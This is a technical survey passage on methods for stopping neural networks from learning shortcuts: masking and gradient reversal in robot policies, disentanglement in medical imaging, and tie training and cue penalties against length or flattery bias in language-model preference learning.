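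Masking can also prevent a policy from learning to combine inputs. Lin and colleagues give the example of an instruction to pick up the cup that is the same colour as the plate. Identifying the cup requires both the image and the instruction, so a policy that trains with only one of them cannot learn the task. They also analyse a small model in which the connection that combines the two inputs starts out active and then shuts down during such training. It then receives no gradient that could reopen it, even if the policy later trains on complete inputs indefinitely. They designed the model to show that this can happen, and it does not measure how often it happens in real networks. In the model, random masks provably keep the connection open if they leave both inputs visible often enough.

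### How much to hide, and how often

Lin and colleagues compared several ways to begin training a robot policy. They finished training each policy on complete inputs, then tested it on 50 two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark.

| First stage of training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete images and instructions | 42.1% |
| Images only | 50.2% |
| Whole images or whole instructions hidden at random | 46.3% |
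| A random 30% of image and instruction tokens hidden | 56.5% |

Hiding scattered pieces worked better than hiding an entire input, as the analysis predicts. The same method also did best on a second benchmark, with humanoid robots, scoring 58.6% against 47.0% for complete inputs.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking*, found that which cameras are hidden also matters. Their robot has a main camera and one on each wrist. On three RoboTwin tasks, a policy trained without masks succeeded in 23.7% of trials, and one trained with generic dropout of whole inputs succeeded in 24.1%. Their method, which hides both wrist cameras together on some steps and always keeps the main view, reached 64.0%. Hiding only one wrist camera gave 32.7%, and hiding the main camera gave 37.0%. They suggest that when one wrist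 view remains, the policy can still match it with the main view in misleading ways.

Much of that improvement depends on also hiding some of the network's action queries, which are internal tokens that collect information for choosing the movement. Hiding camera views alone gave 34.0%, and hiding both gave 60.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

No masking rate works best everywhere. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, hiding 10% of the queries gave 64.0% and hiding 90% gave 43.7%. But OREO improved on eight Atari games as the probability of dropping each code rose from 0.25 to 0.75. These results do not contradict each other, because the two experiments hid different things, one of them internal to the network.

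A schedule that rises and falls gave a less encouraging result. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) hid whichever input the policy attended to most. They raised the probability of hiding it from 0 to 0.6 early in training and lowered it to 0 at the end. Before masking began, an additional penalty on uneven attention had already brought the camera images' share of attention to 0.37. The share fell to 0.19 during masking and returned to 0.37 afterward, so masking had no lasting effect on this measure. When they chose the hidden input at random and omitted the penalty, the share returned to 0.95.

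The finished policy was more robust. When the researchers cut off all the cameras at random for 10% of its decisions, it completed 15 of 30 real-robot trials, the same number as with the cameras working. An ordinary policy dropped from 14 to 2. The policy with randomly chosen masks completed only 4 of 30 even with working cameras, but it also lacked the penalty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using attention to choose what to mask. Each task had only five trials.

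A policy can also learn to act when the cue is hidden but still follow it whenever it is visible, even if it is misleading, as the two-feature model does early in training. Detecting this requires a crossed test with the cue visible, and none of these studies uses one to compare random, scheduled, late and state-dependent masking on the same shortcut.

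## Can a network learn to ignore a shortcut that stays in its input?

Some shortcuts are hard to mask because they affect the whole observation. Changing the camera angle alters every pixel, and a driving policy uses past frames to estimate how fast other cars are moving, but those frames also reveal the driver's previous action. Developers can instead leave the shortcut in the input and add a term to the training loss that discourages the network from representing it or responding to it.

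### Removing the previous action

Wen and colleagues (2020) used this approach on copycat agents, which are policies that repeat the expert's previous action. They tested it on six simulated robots, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. The policies received joint positions but no velocities, so they needed the last two observations to infer how the robot was moving.

Ordinary cloned policies copied their previous actions. On all six robots, a small network could predict the cloned policy's next action from the previous nine more accurately than it could predict the expert's. One walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent.

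The remedy trains three networks together. An encoder E turns the observations into internal activations e, a decoder F computes the action from e, and an adversary D predicts the previous action aₜ₋₁ from e and the correct current action aₜ. E and F minimise the following quantity, while D maximises it:

L(F(e), aₜ) + λ·KL − α·L(D(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

L is the prediction error, and λ and α are constants. The last term lowers the encoder's loss when the adversary predicts badly. Because D already has the current action, the encoder can keep whatever the two actions have in common. The middle term is an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the activations and penalises the encoder for how much information gets through. The table shows average rewards over five training runs.

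| Policy | Ant | Hopper | Humanoid | Reacher | Walker | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 1,750 | 293 | 565 | −64 | 592 | 820 |
| Adversary without the current action | 1,629 | 322 | 607 | −55 | 1,310 | 795 |
| Full method | 2,150 | 1,086 | 671 | −54 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| Expert | 2,348 | 1,780 | 4,963 | −10 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

An adversary that did not receive the current action as an input made the policy worse than ordinary cloning on two of the six robots. Random dropout of the past observations made it worse on five.

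To check what the encoder had removed, Wen and colleagues trained a new network to predict the hopper's previous action from the current action and the policy's activations. Its error was 0.0060, compared with 0.0050 from the current action alone and 0.0004 from the current action and an ordinary clone's activations. The policy's activations therefore held almost no extra information about the previous action. This version of the policy, which had no bottleneck, predicted the expert's recorded actions with about ten times the ordinary clone's error but earned more than twice the reward.

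These observations were short lists of joint positions. With camera images, the improvement was not significant.

### Gradient reversal

The encoder and the adversary need opposite updates from the same loss. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, introduced a gradient reversal layer that lets ordinary gradient descent do this. They wanted a classifier trained on labelled data from one source to work on unlabelled data from another, so their auxiliary classifier predicted the source. For a policy with a known cue, the objective is

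E = L_action(θ_f, θ_a) − λ·L_cue(θ_f, θ_c)

where θ_f, θ_a and θ_c are the parameters of the early layers, the action layers and the cue classifier. Each training step works as follows:

1. The early layers turn the observation into activations, which go to both the action layers and the cue classifier.
2. The action layers predict the action and the classifier predicts the cue.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the action layers to reduce L_action and the classifier to reduce L_cue.
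4. On its way back from the classifier to the early layers, the gradient passes through the reversal layer, which multiplies it by −λ. The early layers therefore change in a direction that reduces L_action but increases L_cue.

The reversal layer has no parameters and leaves the activations unchanged on the way forward. With step size μ, the update of the early layers is

θ_f ← θ_f − μ(∂L_action/∂θ_f − λ·∂L_cue/∂θ_f)

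Suppose that increasing one weight in the brake-light policy makes the lamp stand out more in the activations. The gradient for this weight is −0.5 for the action loss and −0.8 for the cue loss, so increasing the weight lowers both losses. Ordinary training would increase it. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so the weight decreases. With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient is −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the weight still increases. The method can therefore fail because λ is too small.

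A network may still encode a cue even if the accuracy of the classifier trained to detect it falls to chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of a text and used an adversarial classifier to remove information about the writer's race. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance, but a new classifier with the same design, trained on the same data after the encoder was finished, reached 56.0%. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) found the same effect in models that predict age, and attributes it to adversaries with too little capacity and to traits that correlate with the right answer.

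When a cue correlates with the right answer, the training objective can also favour keeping it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses a case in which the cue agrees with the right answer in all the examples closest to the decision boundary. An encoder that mixes in some of the cue then gives the main classifier a lower loss than a clean encoder does. The adversary is equally accurate with both encoders, so its accuracy does not show that the cue is still present.

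### Task scrubbing

Gerigk and colleagues adapted gradient reversal to vision-language-action models that follow a visual cue instead of the instruction. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a classifier that predicts from the images alone which task the robot is doing. The instruction also identifies the task, so the policy can still act correctly if its visual pathway loses this information. The method can therefore work even when the cue and the task agree in every recording, as they did in these experiments.

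The classifier attaches where the visual tokens have been converted for the language model but have not yet entered it. It averages the tokens from all cameras and passes the result through a small two-layer network. The total loss is

L = L_action + w·L_task

where L_task is the classifier's loss and w sets the strength of the reversed gradient. The minus sign is missing because the reversal layer supplies it. SmolVLA normally keeps its visual layers frozen, so the researchers added a small trainable adapter, which initially changes nothing, for the gradient to act on.

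The first experiments used the two simulated bowl tasks with different camera viewpoints. The table shows results without and with scrubbing, averaged over three training runs. SmolVLA-VLM is SmolVLA without its earlier training on robot actions.

| Policy | Success, usual viewpoints | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% → 74% | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 37% → 66% | 4% → 64% | 45% → 0% |
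| SmolVLA-VLM | 34% → 66% | 4% → 64% | 17% → 0% |
| MiniVLA | 50% → 44% | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% |
| π0 | 70% → 69% | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% |
| π0.5 | 66% → 45% | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% |

π0 stopped following the viewpoint, although it still failed about half of the crossed episodes. π0.5 improved in only two of its three runs, and in the other its shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. Its success from the usual viewpoints also fell by 21 percentage points.

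Scrubbing helped SmolVLA too, although that policy had no shortcut episodes to begin with, so the method must also reduce other failures.

In another simulator, the robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right. All the training recordings with a brown background showed the left-hand task, and all those with a white background showed the right-hand one. Without scrubbing, four of the five policies tested had shortcut rates of 100%. Scrubbing reduced the rate to zero for three of them and to 39% for π0.5. But it sometimes greatly reduced success on the training combinations, from 95% to 50% for SmolVLA-VLM and from 97% to 57% for π0.5.

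In the third setting, a real two-armed robot placed a cup to its left or right. In training, a purple cup went to the left and a green one to the right. In a harder version, a blue towel also appeared in the background of every left-hand demonstration. With both cues, SmolVLA-V1 followed them in all 40 crossed trials before scrubbing and succeeded in all 40 afterwards. SmolVLA's success rose from 47.5% to 92.5%, and its shortcut rate fell from 27.5% to zero. With cup colour alone, the unscrubbed policies followed the cue much less often, but scrubbing still raised crossed success from 77.5% to 95% for one policy and from 57.5% to 87.5% for the other. Each condition used a single training run.

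### An unstable cue

New probes could still identify the task after training, so Gerigk and colleagues conclude that scrubbing makes the cue unstable but does not remove it. The reversed gradient keeps changing how the visual layers represent the task, so the action layers cannot learn a lasting rule from that representation. The instruction stays the same throughout training and becomes the easier signal to use.

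Two observations support the explanation that the classifier failed during training because the representation kept changing. The language share, which measures the instruction's influence relative to the cue's, rose sharply during scrubbing. The later probes were also linear, and so simpler than the two-layer classifier, which means the classifier probably did not fail for lack of capacity.

The researchers also tried to increase the instruction's influence directly, by penalising the average attention from the action tokens to the image tokens. This raised the language share, but π0 succeeded in only 3% of crossed episodes and π0.5 in none. The penalty worked better for SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1, which reached 67% and 56%, compared with 73% and 64% after scrubbing. Attention weights measure how much one token draws from another but not what information it receives. Instruction tokens, for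 example, may already contain image information when the action tokens attend to them.

### Predicting a future without the cue

A policy can also learn from an extra target that contains information about the task but not the cue. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds such a target in two stages.

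They first make altered copies of about 158,000 robot recordings, changing the viewpoint, background, lighting, camera characteristics or image quality. A task encoder learns to give similar vectors to two differently altered copies of the same clip. A domain encoder learns to give similar vectors to different clips with the same alteration. Both use the loss

−log( exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ⁺)/τ) )

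where zᵢ and zᵢ⁺ are the vectors of a matching pair, sim is their similarity, τ is a constant and the sum covers all the pairs in the batch. The loss is low when a clip's vector is much closer to its match than to the others. An additional penalty discourages correlation between the task and domain vectors.

The policy then learns to predict the task vector of the next few frames. It computes its movement from this prediction and a representation of the present. Another penalty keeps that representation uncorrelated with the domain vector. The two encoders are needed only in training.

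In the main test, the researchers used ten simulated tasks, five recorded from the left and five from the right, and then swapped the viewpoints. They also trained versions that lacked parts of the method.

| Training | Success, usual viewpoints | Success, crossed | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 68% | 0% | 73% |
| Ordinary cloning with the altered recordings | 82% | 2% | 69% |
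| Future prediction with an ordinary video encoder | 76% | 0% | 65% |
| Separate task and domain vectors, no future prediction | 50% | 62% | 3% |
| Full method | 66% | 58% | 5% |

Neither the altered recordings alone nor predicting the future with vectors that still contained the viewpoint made much difference. Separating the task from the viewpoint removed most of the shortcut behaviour, even without future prediction. Future prediction mainly helped the policy keep succeeding from the usual viewpoints.

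Results on a real robot were similar. When the researchers swapped the pairings of target colour and viewpoint, ordinary cloning followed the instruction in 29.7% of trials and the full method in 80.2%, with no shortcut episodes. A version that predicted the present task vector did about as well, at 83.3%. Predicting the future improved results by about five points under other visual changes, such as shadows and clutter.

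The altered recordings included changes of viewpoint, and viewpoint was also the cue in the simulated crossed test, so the results do not show that the method would protect a policy from a kind of cue its developers had not thought to vary. Kim and colleagues also point out that a background can be irrelevant in one task and necessary in another, so removing it in every task could harm control.

### Penalising the response to marked features

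If a person can mark the irrelevant parts of an input, training can penalise the network for responding to them. An established method called "right for the right reasons" adds the term

λ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x)‖²

to the loss. The mask m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for relevant ones, and the gradient ∇ₓf(x) measures how much the network's output f would change if each part of the input x changed slightly. In the driving example, the penalty would be high if a slight change in the lamp's brightness changed the policy's output.

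The penalty can miss a shortcut because the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the lamp's brightness is 0 or 1 in every training frame. A policy's output could be flat around 0 and around 1 but rise steeply in between. The penalty would then be zero, even though the policy would depend entirely on the lamp.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) therefore penalises the largest gradient that occurs as the marked features vary within a chosen range. In the lamp example, a wide enough range would include the steep part. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large networks, so the paper approximates it by trying random changes to the marked features, searching for one that gives a large gradient, or calculating an upper bound. The table gives worst-group accuracy on three image datasets.

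| Training | Digits with an added decoy | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty at the training example | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Largest gradient, random changes | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Largest gradient, upper bound | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

Some results varied greatly between runs, with standard deviations above 20 points for two of the methods on the plant images. The upper-bound version did not run on the largest dataset or on text.

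Masks for a fifth of the training examples were enough to reduce reliance on the shortcut. How accurately the masks marked the shortcut mattered more than how many there were. Masks that were too small did little harm, but masks that were too large covered core features and lowered the classifier's accuracy the most. Ghitu and colleagues tested only classifiers. Such a mask suits a dashboard lamp, which stays in one place, better than a camera angle, which affects every pixel.

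### Separating the disease from the patient

Researchers can directly compare several of these methods on medical images, because they can control how strongly a cue accompanies a disease. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) used chest X-rays in which a patient's sex matched the presence of fluid around the lungs in 95% of training images. They also used eye scans, where the cue was an artificial noise pattern, and handwritten digits, where it was line thickness.

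Disentanglement divides the network's activations into two parts, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the cue. The loss is

L = L_classification + λ·D(z₁, z₂)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two parts and D measures the statistical dependence between them. One choice of D is distance correlation, which compares the distances between examples in the two parts. Another is an estimate of mutual information, which requires training an additional network. Here the cue keeps a place of its own in the network, whereas gradient reversal works to remove it from the activations altogether.

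The next table shows performance when the researchers reversed the correlation in the test images. Performance is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 50% is chance.

| Training | Chest X-rays | Eye scans | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46% | 74% | 88% |
| Rebalancing | 84% | 90% | 97% |
| Gradient reversal | 64% | 93% | 96% |
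| Distance correlation | 49% | 88% | 92% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| Mutual information | 85% | 97% | 98% |

On the X-rays, rebalancing alone did far better than gradient reversal and almost as well as the best methods. One reason may be that these classifiers got all their information about the disease from the same image as the cue, whereas the robot also had an instruction. An adversary that removed signs of the patient's sex could therefore also remove signs of the disease that correlated with sex.

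Rebalancing alone left much of the cue in the network. A simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the disease part of the activations with 67% accuracy, compared with 85% after ordinary training and 54% after rebalancing combined with distance correlation. Estimating mutual information removed about as much of the cue as that combination, but training on the X-rays took 52 minutes instead of 3.

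Rebalancing was possible here because 5% of the training images were exceptions, which Gerigk and colleagues' robot recordings lacked.

### Erasing whatever is easy to learn

All the methods above need some information about the cue. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, instead assume that a shortcut is easier to compute than the core feature and therefore appears in earlier layers. They attach an auxiliary classifier to an intermediate layer and train it to predict the right answer rather than the cue. At regular intervals, training changes the layers below the classifier until it gives every possible answer equal probability. This erases the features the classifier used, so the later layers have to learn others.

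On images that paired a simple digit with a photograph, the sieve suppressed the digit and made the photograph's content easier to recover from the later layers. It also improved accuracy by about 11% relative to the best alternative on real photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to mislabel. Tiwari and Shenoy (2024) also report in *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias* that predictions from early layers are wrong more often, and with more confidence, on examples with spurious features.

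The sieve would also erase a core feature if that feature were easy. To guard against this, Tiwari and Shenoy use validation data to choose the sieve's position and strength, and they include the option of no erasure. If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, the setting that scores best may be one that keeps the shortcut. They tested the sieve only on image classifiers.

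### What the methods require

| Method | What the developer must supply | What it has been tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary for the previous action | The expert's actions, which the recordings already contain | Simulated robots |
| Task scrubbing | A task label for every recording, and visual layers or an adapter that can be trained | Simulated and real robots, two tasks at a time |
| Cue-free prediction targets | Recordings altered in the ways the cue might vary | Simulated and real robots |
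| Attribution penalties | Masks of irrelevant features for some examples | Image and text classifiers |
| Disentanglement | A cue label for every training image | Image classifiers |
| Feature sieve | Validation data that reveal reliance on the shortcut | Image classifiers |

Task scrubbing needs no label for the viewpoint or background, because its classifier predicts the task. But it needs a suitable strength w, which ranged from 0.5 for π0 to 12 for MiniVLA in the bowl tasks. For SmolVLA-V1, w was 1 in those tasks and 0.175 in the cube task. Gerigk and colleagues chose these values based on the shortcut rate and success in crossed tests of one training run. This makes the simulated results somewhat optimistic, because a developer who did not know the cue could not build the crossed tests needed to set w. The real-robot results are stronger in this respect because the researchers reused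 the values from the bowl tasks.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a way to choose the strength of gradient reversal without labels from the new setting. The method trains a classifier on labelled data from the old setting, uses that classifier to label examples from the new setting, and trains a second classifier on those labels. If the second classifier does well on held-out data from the old setting, the strength is probably suitable. The method still requires unlabelled examples from the new setting. Gerigk and colleagues leave open how to choose w for a robot policy from in-distribution results alone.

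## How are shortcuts withheld when language models learn from preferences and rewards?

Most chatbots learn partly from comparisons, in which annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Training makes the model more likely to write responses like the chosen ones. The chosen responses are often better, but they also tend to be longer, to contain more lists, or to agree with what the user already believes. The model can learn to produce these traits instead of better answers. Masking these traits is little help because every response has some length and tone, so developers change the comparisons or the reward instead.

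### Learning from comparisons

The usual first step is to train a reward model, a network that gives each response a score r. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which annotators prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 73%. Training minimises the logistic loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), with the difference in scores as the margin. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

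Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. It scores a response y as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability of y under the model being trained, π_ref(y) is its probability under the original model, and β is a constant, often 0.1. If training makes the chosen response three times as likely as before and the rejected one a third as likely, their scores differ by 0.1 × log 9, or 0.22, which corresponds to a preference probability of 55%.

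Both methods learn only from how the two responses differ. If the chosen response is longer in most pairs, a preference for length reduces the loss. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) treat this as the same problem as a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. Some cues are less obvious than length. For example, a model may associate a topic such as food with positive sentiment, whatever the response says about it.

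### Two ways a cue gains weight

Moya and colleagues analyse a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of its features. Take one core feature, the quality of the response, and one cue, its length. Let u be the chosen response's quality minus the rejected one's, and let z be the same difference in length. The margin is m = wu + vz, where w and v are the weights that training has added, multiplied by β. For small margins, the weights at which training settles follow in three steps:

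1. The logistic loss is close to log 2 − m/2 + m²/8.
2. Averaging this over all pairs and setting its derivatives to zero gives wE[u²] + vE[uz] = 2E[u] and wE[uz] + vE[z²] = 2E[z], where E means the average over pairs.
3. Solving for the cue's weight gives v = 2(E[u²]E[z] − E[uz]E[u]) / (E[u²]E[z²] − E[uz]²).

Moya and colleagues call the first term in the numerator mean bias, meaning that chosen responses are longer on average. The second term is leakage, which occurs when length differences go together with quality differences. The table gives the weights for invented averages, with E[u] = 0.1 and E[u²] = E[z²] = 1.

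| E[z] | E[uz] | Core weight w | Cue weight v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | −0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the second row, leakage alone makes the weight negative. The approximate loss pulls every margin towards the same value, and length is greatest where quality differs most, so a small penalty on length evens out the margins.

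In the last row the two channels cancel. This happens whenever annotators choose with exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities, based on quality alone, and the policy can measure quality without error. DPO is then a correctly specified logistic regression, and with unlimited data it recovers the annotators' weights, including zero on length. This is consistent with Moya and colleagues' theorem, because they prove only that the cue's weight is generically non-zero. In practice a policy measures quality imperfectly, so length helps predict which response the annotators chose. Annotators may also like longer answers regardless of quality.

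The formula for v contains only averages, so adding pairs from the same source leaves it unchanged, just as adding driving data with the same share of exceptions does. Moya and colleagues divide the loss of performance after a change in the data into an estimation error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n pairs, and a shift error, which does not shrink. They found the same pattern in a small neural network whose inputs mixed the core features and cues together. When they reversed the correlation in the test data, the network ranked the better option higher only about 25% of the time, and this hardly changed as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

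### Changing the training method

A different training method might help if more data does not. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization). Supervised fine-tuning, a form of behavioural cloning, imitates the chosen responses and ignores the rejected ones. KTO, like DPO, learns from preferences. The researchers trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a planted pattern. The table shows how average accuracy changed between the two levels for four of the nine patterns.

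| Task and pattern | Fine-tuning | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: correct solutions contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Maths: every correct answer lies between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Questions about a document: correct answers contain a certain word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 31.1% → 30.6% | 30.5% → 30.7% |
| Questions about a document: the chosen response is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |

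DPO and KTO did better at maths and fine-tuning did better on documents, but these differences were already present at 10%, so they are weak evidence of resistance to shortcuts. The change in accuracy from 10% to 90% is a better measure. DPO's average accuracy never fell by more than 3 points on any of the nine patterns, while fine-tuning lost 36 points when the chosen responses were all "no answer". DPO may have been more stable partly because it made one pass through the data, while fine-tuning made three at a higher learning rate.

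The planted words barely affected accuracy under any method, but the models may still have learned to use them. A model can insert a needless word into a correct solution, and a test that checks only the final number will not detect it.

### Why a tie shrinks the cue's weight

Moya and colleagues change the comparisons. Their method, tie training, adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in the cue, and labels one response in each pair as the winner at random. The loss function stays the same. Suppose that one response in a tie exceeds the other by d in length. The effect on the weights is as follows:

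1. The difference in quality is zero, so the margin in favour of the longer response is vd. The core weight does not appear in it, and the tie therefore exerts no direct force on that weight.
2. Half the time the longer response is the labelled winner. Gradient descent then raises v by an amount proportional to dσ(−vd).
3. Half the time the shorter response is the winner, and gradient descent lowers v by an amount proportional to dσ(vd).
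4. The average change is proportional to −(d/2) tanh(vd/2). This is negative when v is positive, positive when v is negative, and zero when v is zero.

If vd is 2, for example, a label that favours the longer response pushes the weight up by 0.12d, and a label that favours the shorter response pushes it down by 0.88d. The second change is larger because the policy already strongly favoured the longer response.

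The ordinary pairs keep pushing the cue's weight up, so it settles somewhere above zero. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the training set, λ the average squared difference in the cue within those pairs, and τ the same quantity within the ties. If all the cues vary equally and independently, Moya and colleagues prove that the weight shrinks to at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ)

of its former size. If τ is five times λ, making 10% of the training set ties reduces the weight to 64% of its former size or less, and making 30% ties reduces it to 32% or less. Ties with a large contrast in the cue therefore do more than ties with a small one. The labels must also be balanced. If the shorter response won every tie, the policy would learn to prefer short responses.

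A developer could instead collect pairs in which the better response is shorter, which amounts to adding exceptions, as reweighting by group does. Each such pair pushes harder against the length cue than a tie does. But the developer has to know the cue to find these pairs, and too many of them would make the weight on length negative. Ties push the weight only as far as zero, and they act on every cue that differs between the two responses, including cues nobody has thought of.

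### Choosing hotels

In the largest test of the method, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with one billion parameters, read descriptions of two hotels and chose the better one for a user. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, such as the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but correlated almost perfectly with it in the 5,000 training pairs.

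Moya and colleagues trained one version on these pairs alone and others on the same pairs plus ties, which made up 30% of the enlarged training set. In informative ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the most attractive value of every irrelevant detail and the other had the least attractive. In uninformative ties, the details followed the small remaining difference in quality. The tests kept the correlation, removed it or reversed it.

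| Training | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by more than 22 points without lowering accuracy on familiar data. The extra training examples alone do not explain this, because the uninformative ties added just as many. When the researchers varied the share of ties and repeated each run five times, the first 10% produced about half of the total improvement.

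The model trained on informative ties did better when the cues were reversed than when they were merely uninformative, which is odd because a model that still relied on the cues should do worse. The way those ties were built may explain this. All seven cues always moved together, so the ties penalised only their combined effect. The model could, for example, have kept a positive weight on lobby size and a negative one on building age, which would cancel when the cues moved together but not when they varied separately.

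The benchmark is artificial, and the correlation in it is stronger than most real ones. In real preference data, length and quality are hard to separate, and nobody has a formula for the quality of an answer.

### Who decides what is equal?

Tie training therefore depends on someone judging that two responses are equally good. Annotators whose judgements are unreliable enough to create a shortcut may also misjudge ties.

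If a judge mistakenly calls pairs equal because of a bias towards length, the policy learns that bias from the ties. Suppose that the judge unconsciously treats one unit of length as worth k units of quality. In every pair this judge calls equal, the longer response is worse, and the quality difference u and length difference z satisfy u = −kz. The margin is then wu + vz = (v − kw)z. Balanced labels push this margin towards zero and therefore push v towards kw, where the policy trades quality for length at the same rate as the judge.

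Mistakes unrelated to the cue are much less harmful and mainly add a mild penalty on the core weight. In a linear model, Moya and colleagues used near-ties in which quality varied a little and the cues varied a lot. The cues' weights still fell sharply, and the core weights moved closer to what training without the cues would have produced. The hotel ties were also only approximate.

Tie training cannot make a policy more discerning than the best available judge, but it can reduce the policy's reliance on features that mislead hastier judges. Annotators who check facts and run code could assess a small number of pairs, while quick judgements supply most of the data. Alternatively, a language model could rewrite a response in many ways that leave its quality unchanged, and people could then verify the result. This also avoids the harder task of deciding which of two nearly equal responses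 is slightly better, where a small bias towards length would lead annotators to consistently favour the longer one.

Moya and colleagues have not established how much inequality the method tolerates, and they leave open how to construct ties at scale. Their proofs also assume small margins and a log-linear policy.

### Selecting the most useful ties

Reliable ties are costly, so it helps to know which ones matter. The push from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the policy's margin between the two responses. If the policy already scores them equally, training on the tie changes nothing. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, turn this into a procedure:

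1. Train a policy on the ordinary comparisons alone.
2. Make candidate ties by taking chosen responses and altering only the cue.
3. Calculate the policy's margin on every candidate. This requires running the policy and the original model on each response, but no training.
4. Keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction, label them at random, and train a new policy on the comparisons and these ties together.

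A large margin does not guarantee that a tie is useful, because when there are several cues, a tie that reduces the weight on one can shift reliance to another. A more exact score, called influence, estimates how much each tie would lower the total contribution of all the cues after the other weights readjust. In a log-linear model, its sign matched that of the actual effect for 99.8% of ties. But influence takes a lot of computation in a large network. Moya, Matlia and colleagues prove that, for small additions of ties, ranking by margin is on average the best available substitute if the differences between tied responses follow a bell curve with the same shape as in the original data.

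They tested the procedure on a new version of the hotel task, in which the irrelevant details matched quality for 85% of hotels. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached 92.1% accuracy when the ties had the largest margins and 74.6% when they were random. In a second task, the safer of two responses was always preferred and usually contained more emojis, and selection raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%. On the hotel task, ranking ties by margin worked about as well as ranking them by influence, and on the emoji task it worked better.

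High accuracy on reversed data can be misleading, because a policy that had learned to penalize the cue would also do well. The researchers therefore ran another test in which the cue carried no information. In the log-linear model, accuracy on this test was 71.0% without ties, 77.1% with 100 random ties and 80.2% with 100 selected ones, so selection had reduced reliance on the cue and not just reversed it. Accuracy on familiar data fell slightly, from 86.0% to 84.2%, when training used every available tie, because the cue did help to predict the winner there.

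Selection saves training time but requires an existing pool of ties. In these experiments, the researchers knew the cue and could edit it out exactly. Tie training has the advantage that it can act on unknown cues, but this would require a more varied pool.

### Reward models with named cues

When the cues are known, a developer can also penalise the reward model for following them. Ye and colleagues do this with PRISM, which handles several cues at once. Software measures each response's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and GPT-4o, a language model, rates properties such as how far the response flatters the user, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward model then minimises

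−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − λ₁K) + λ₂ Σ corr(r, cueⱼ)²

K is close to 1 when the two responses have similar cues and close to 0 when their cues are very different. Subtracting K requires a larger difference in scores for pairs with similar cues, where the cues cannot explain the preference, so these pairs have more influence on training. With λ₁ at its highest value of 0.1, a pair with identical cues has only about 5% more influence than one with very different cues, if the model scores both responses in each pair equally. The second term penalises any correlation between the reward and each cue across a batch of responses.

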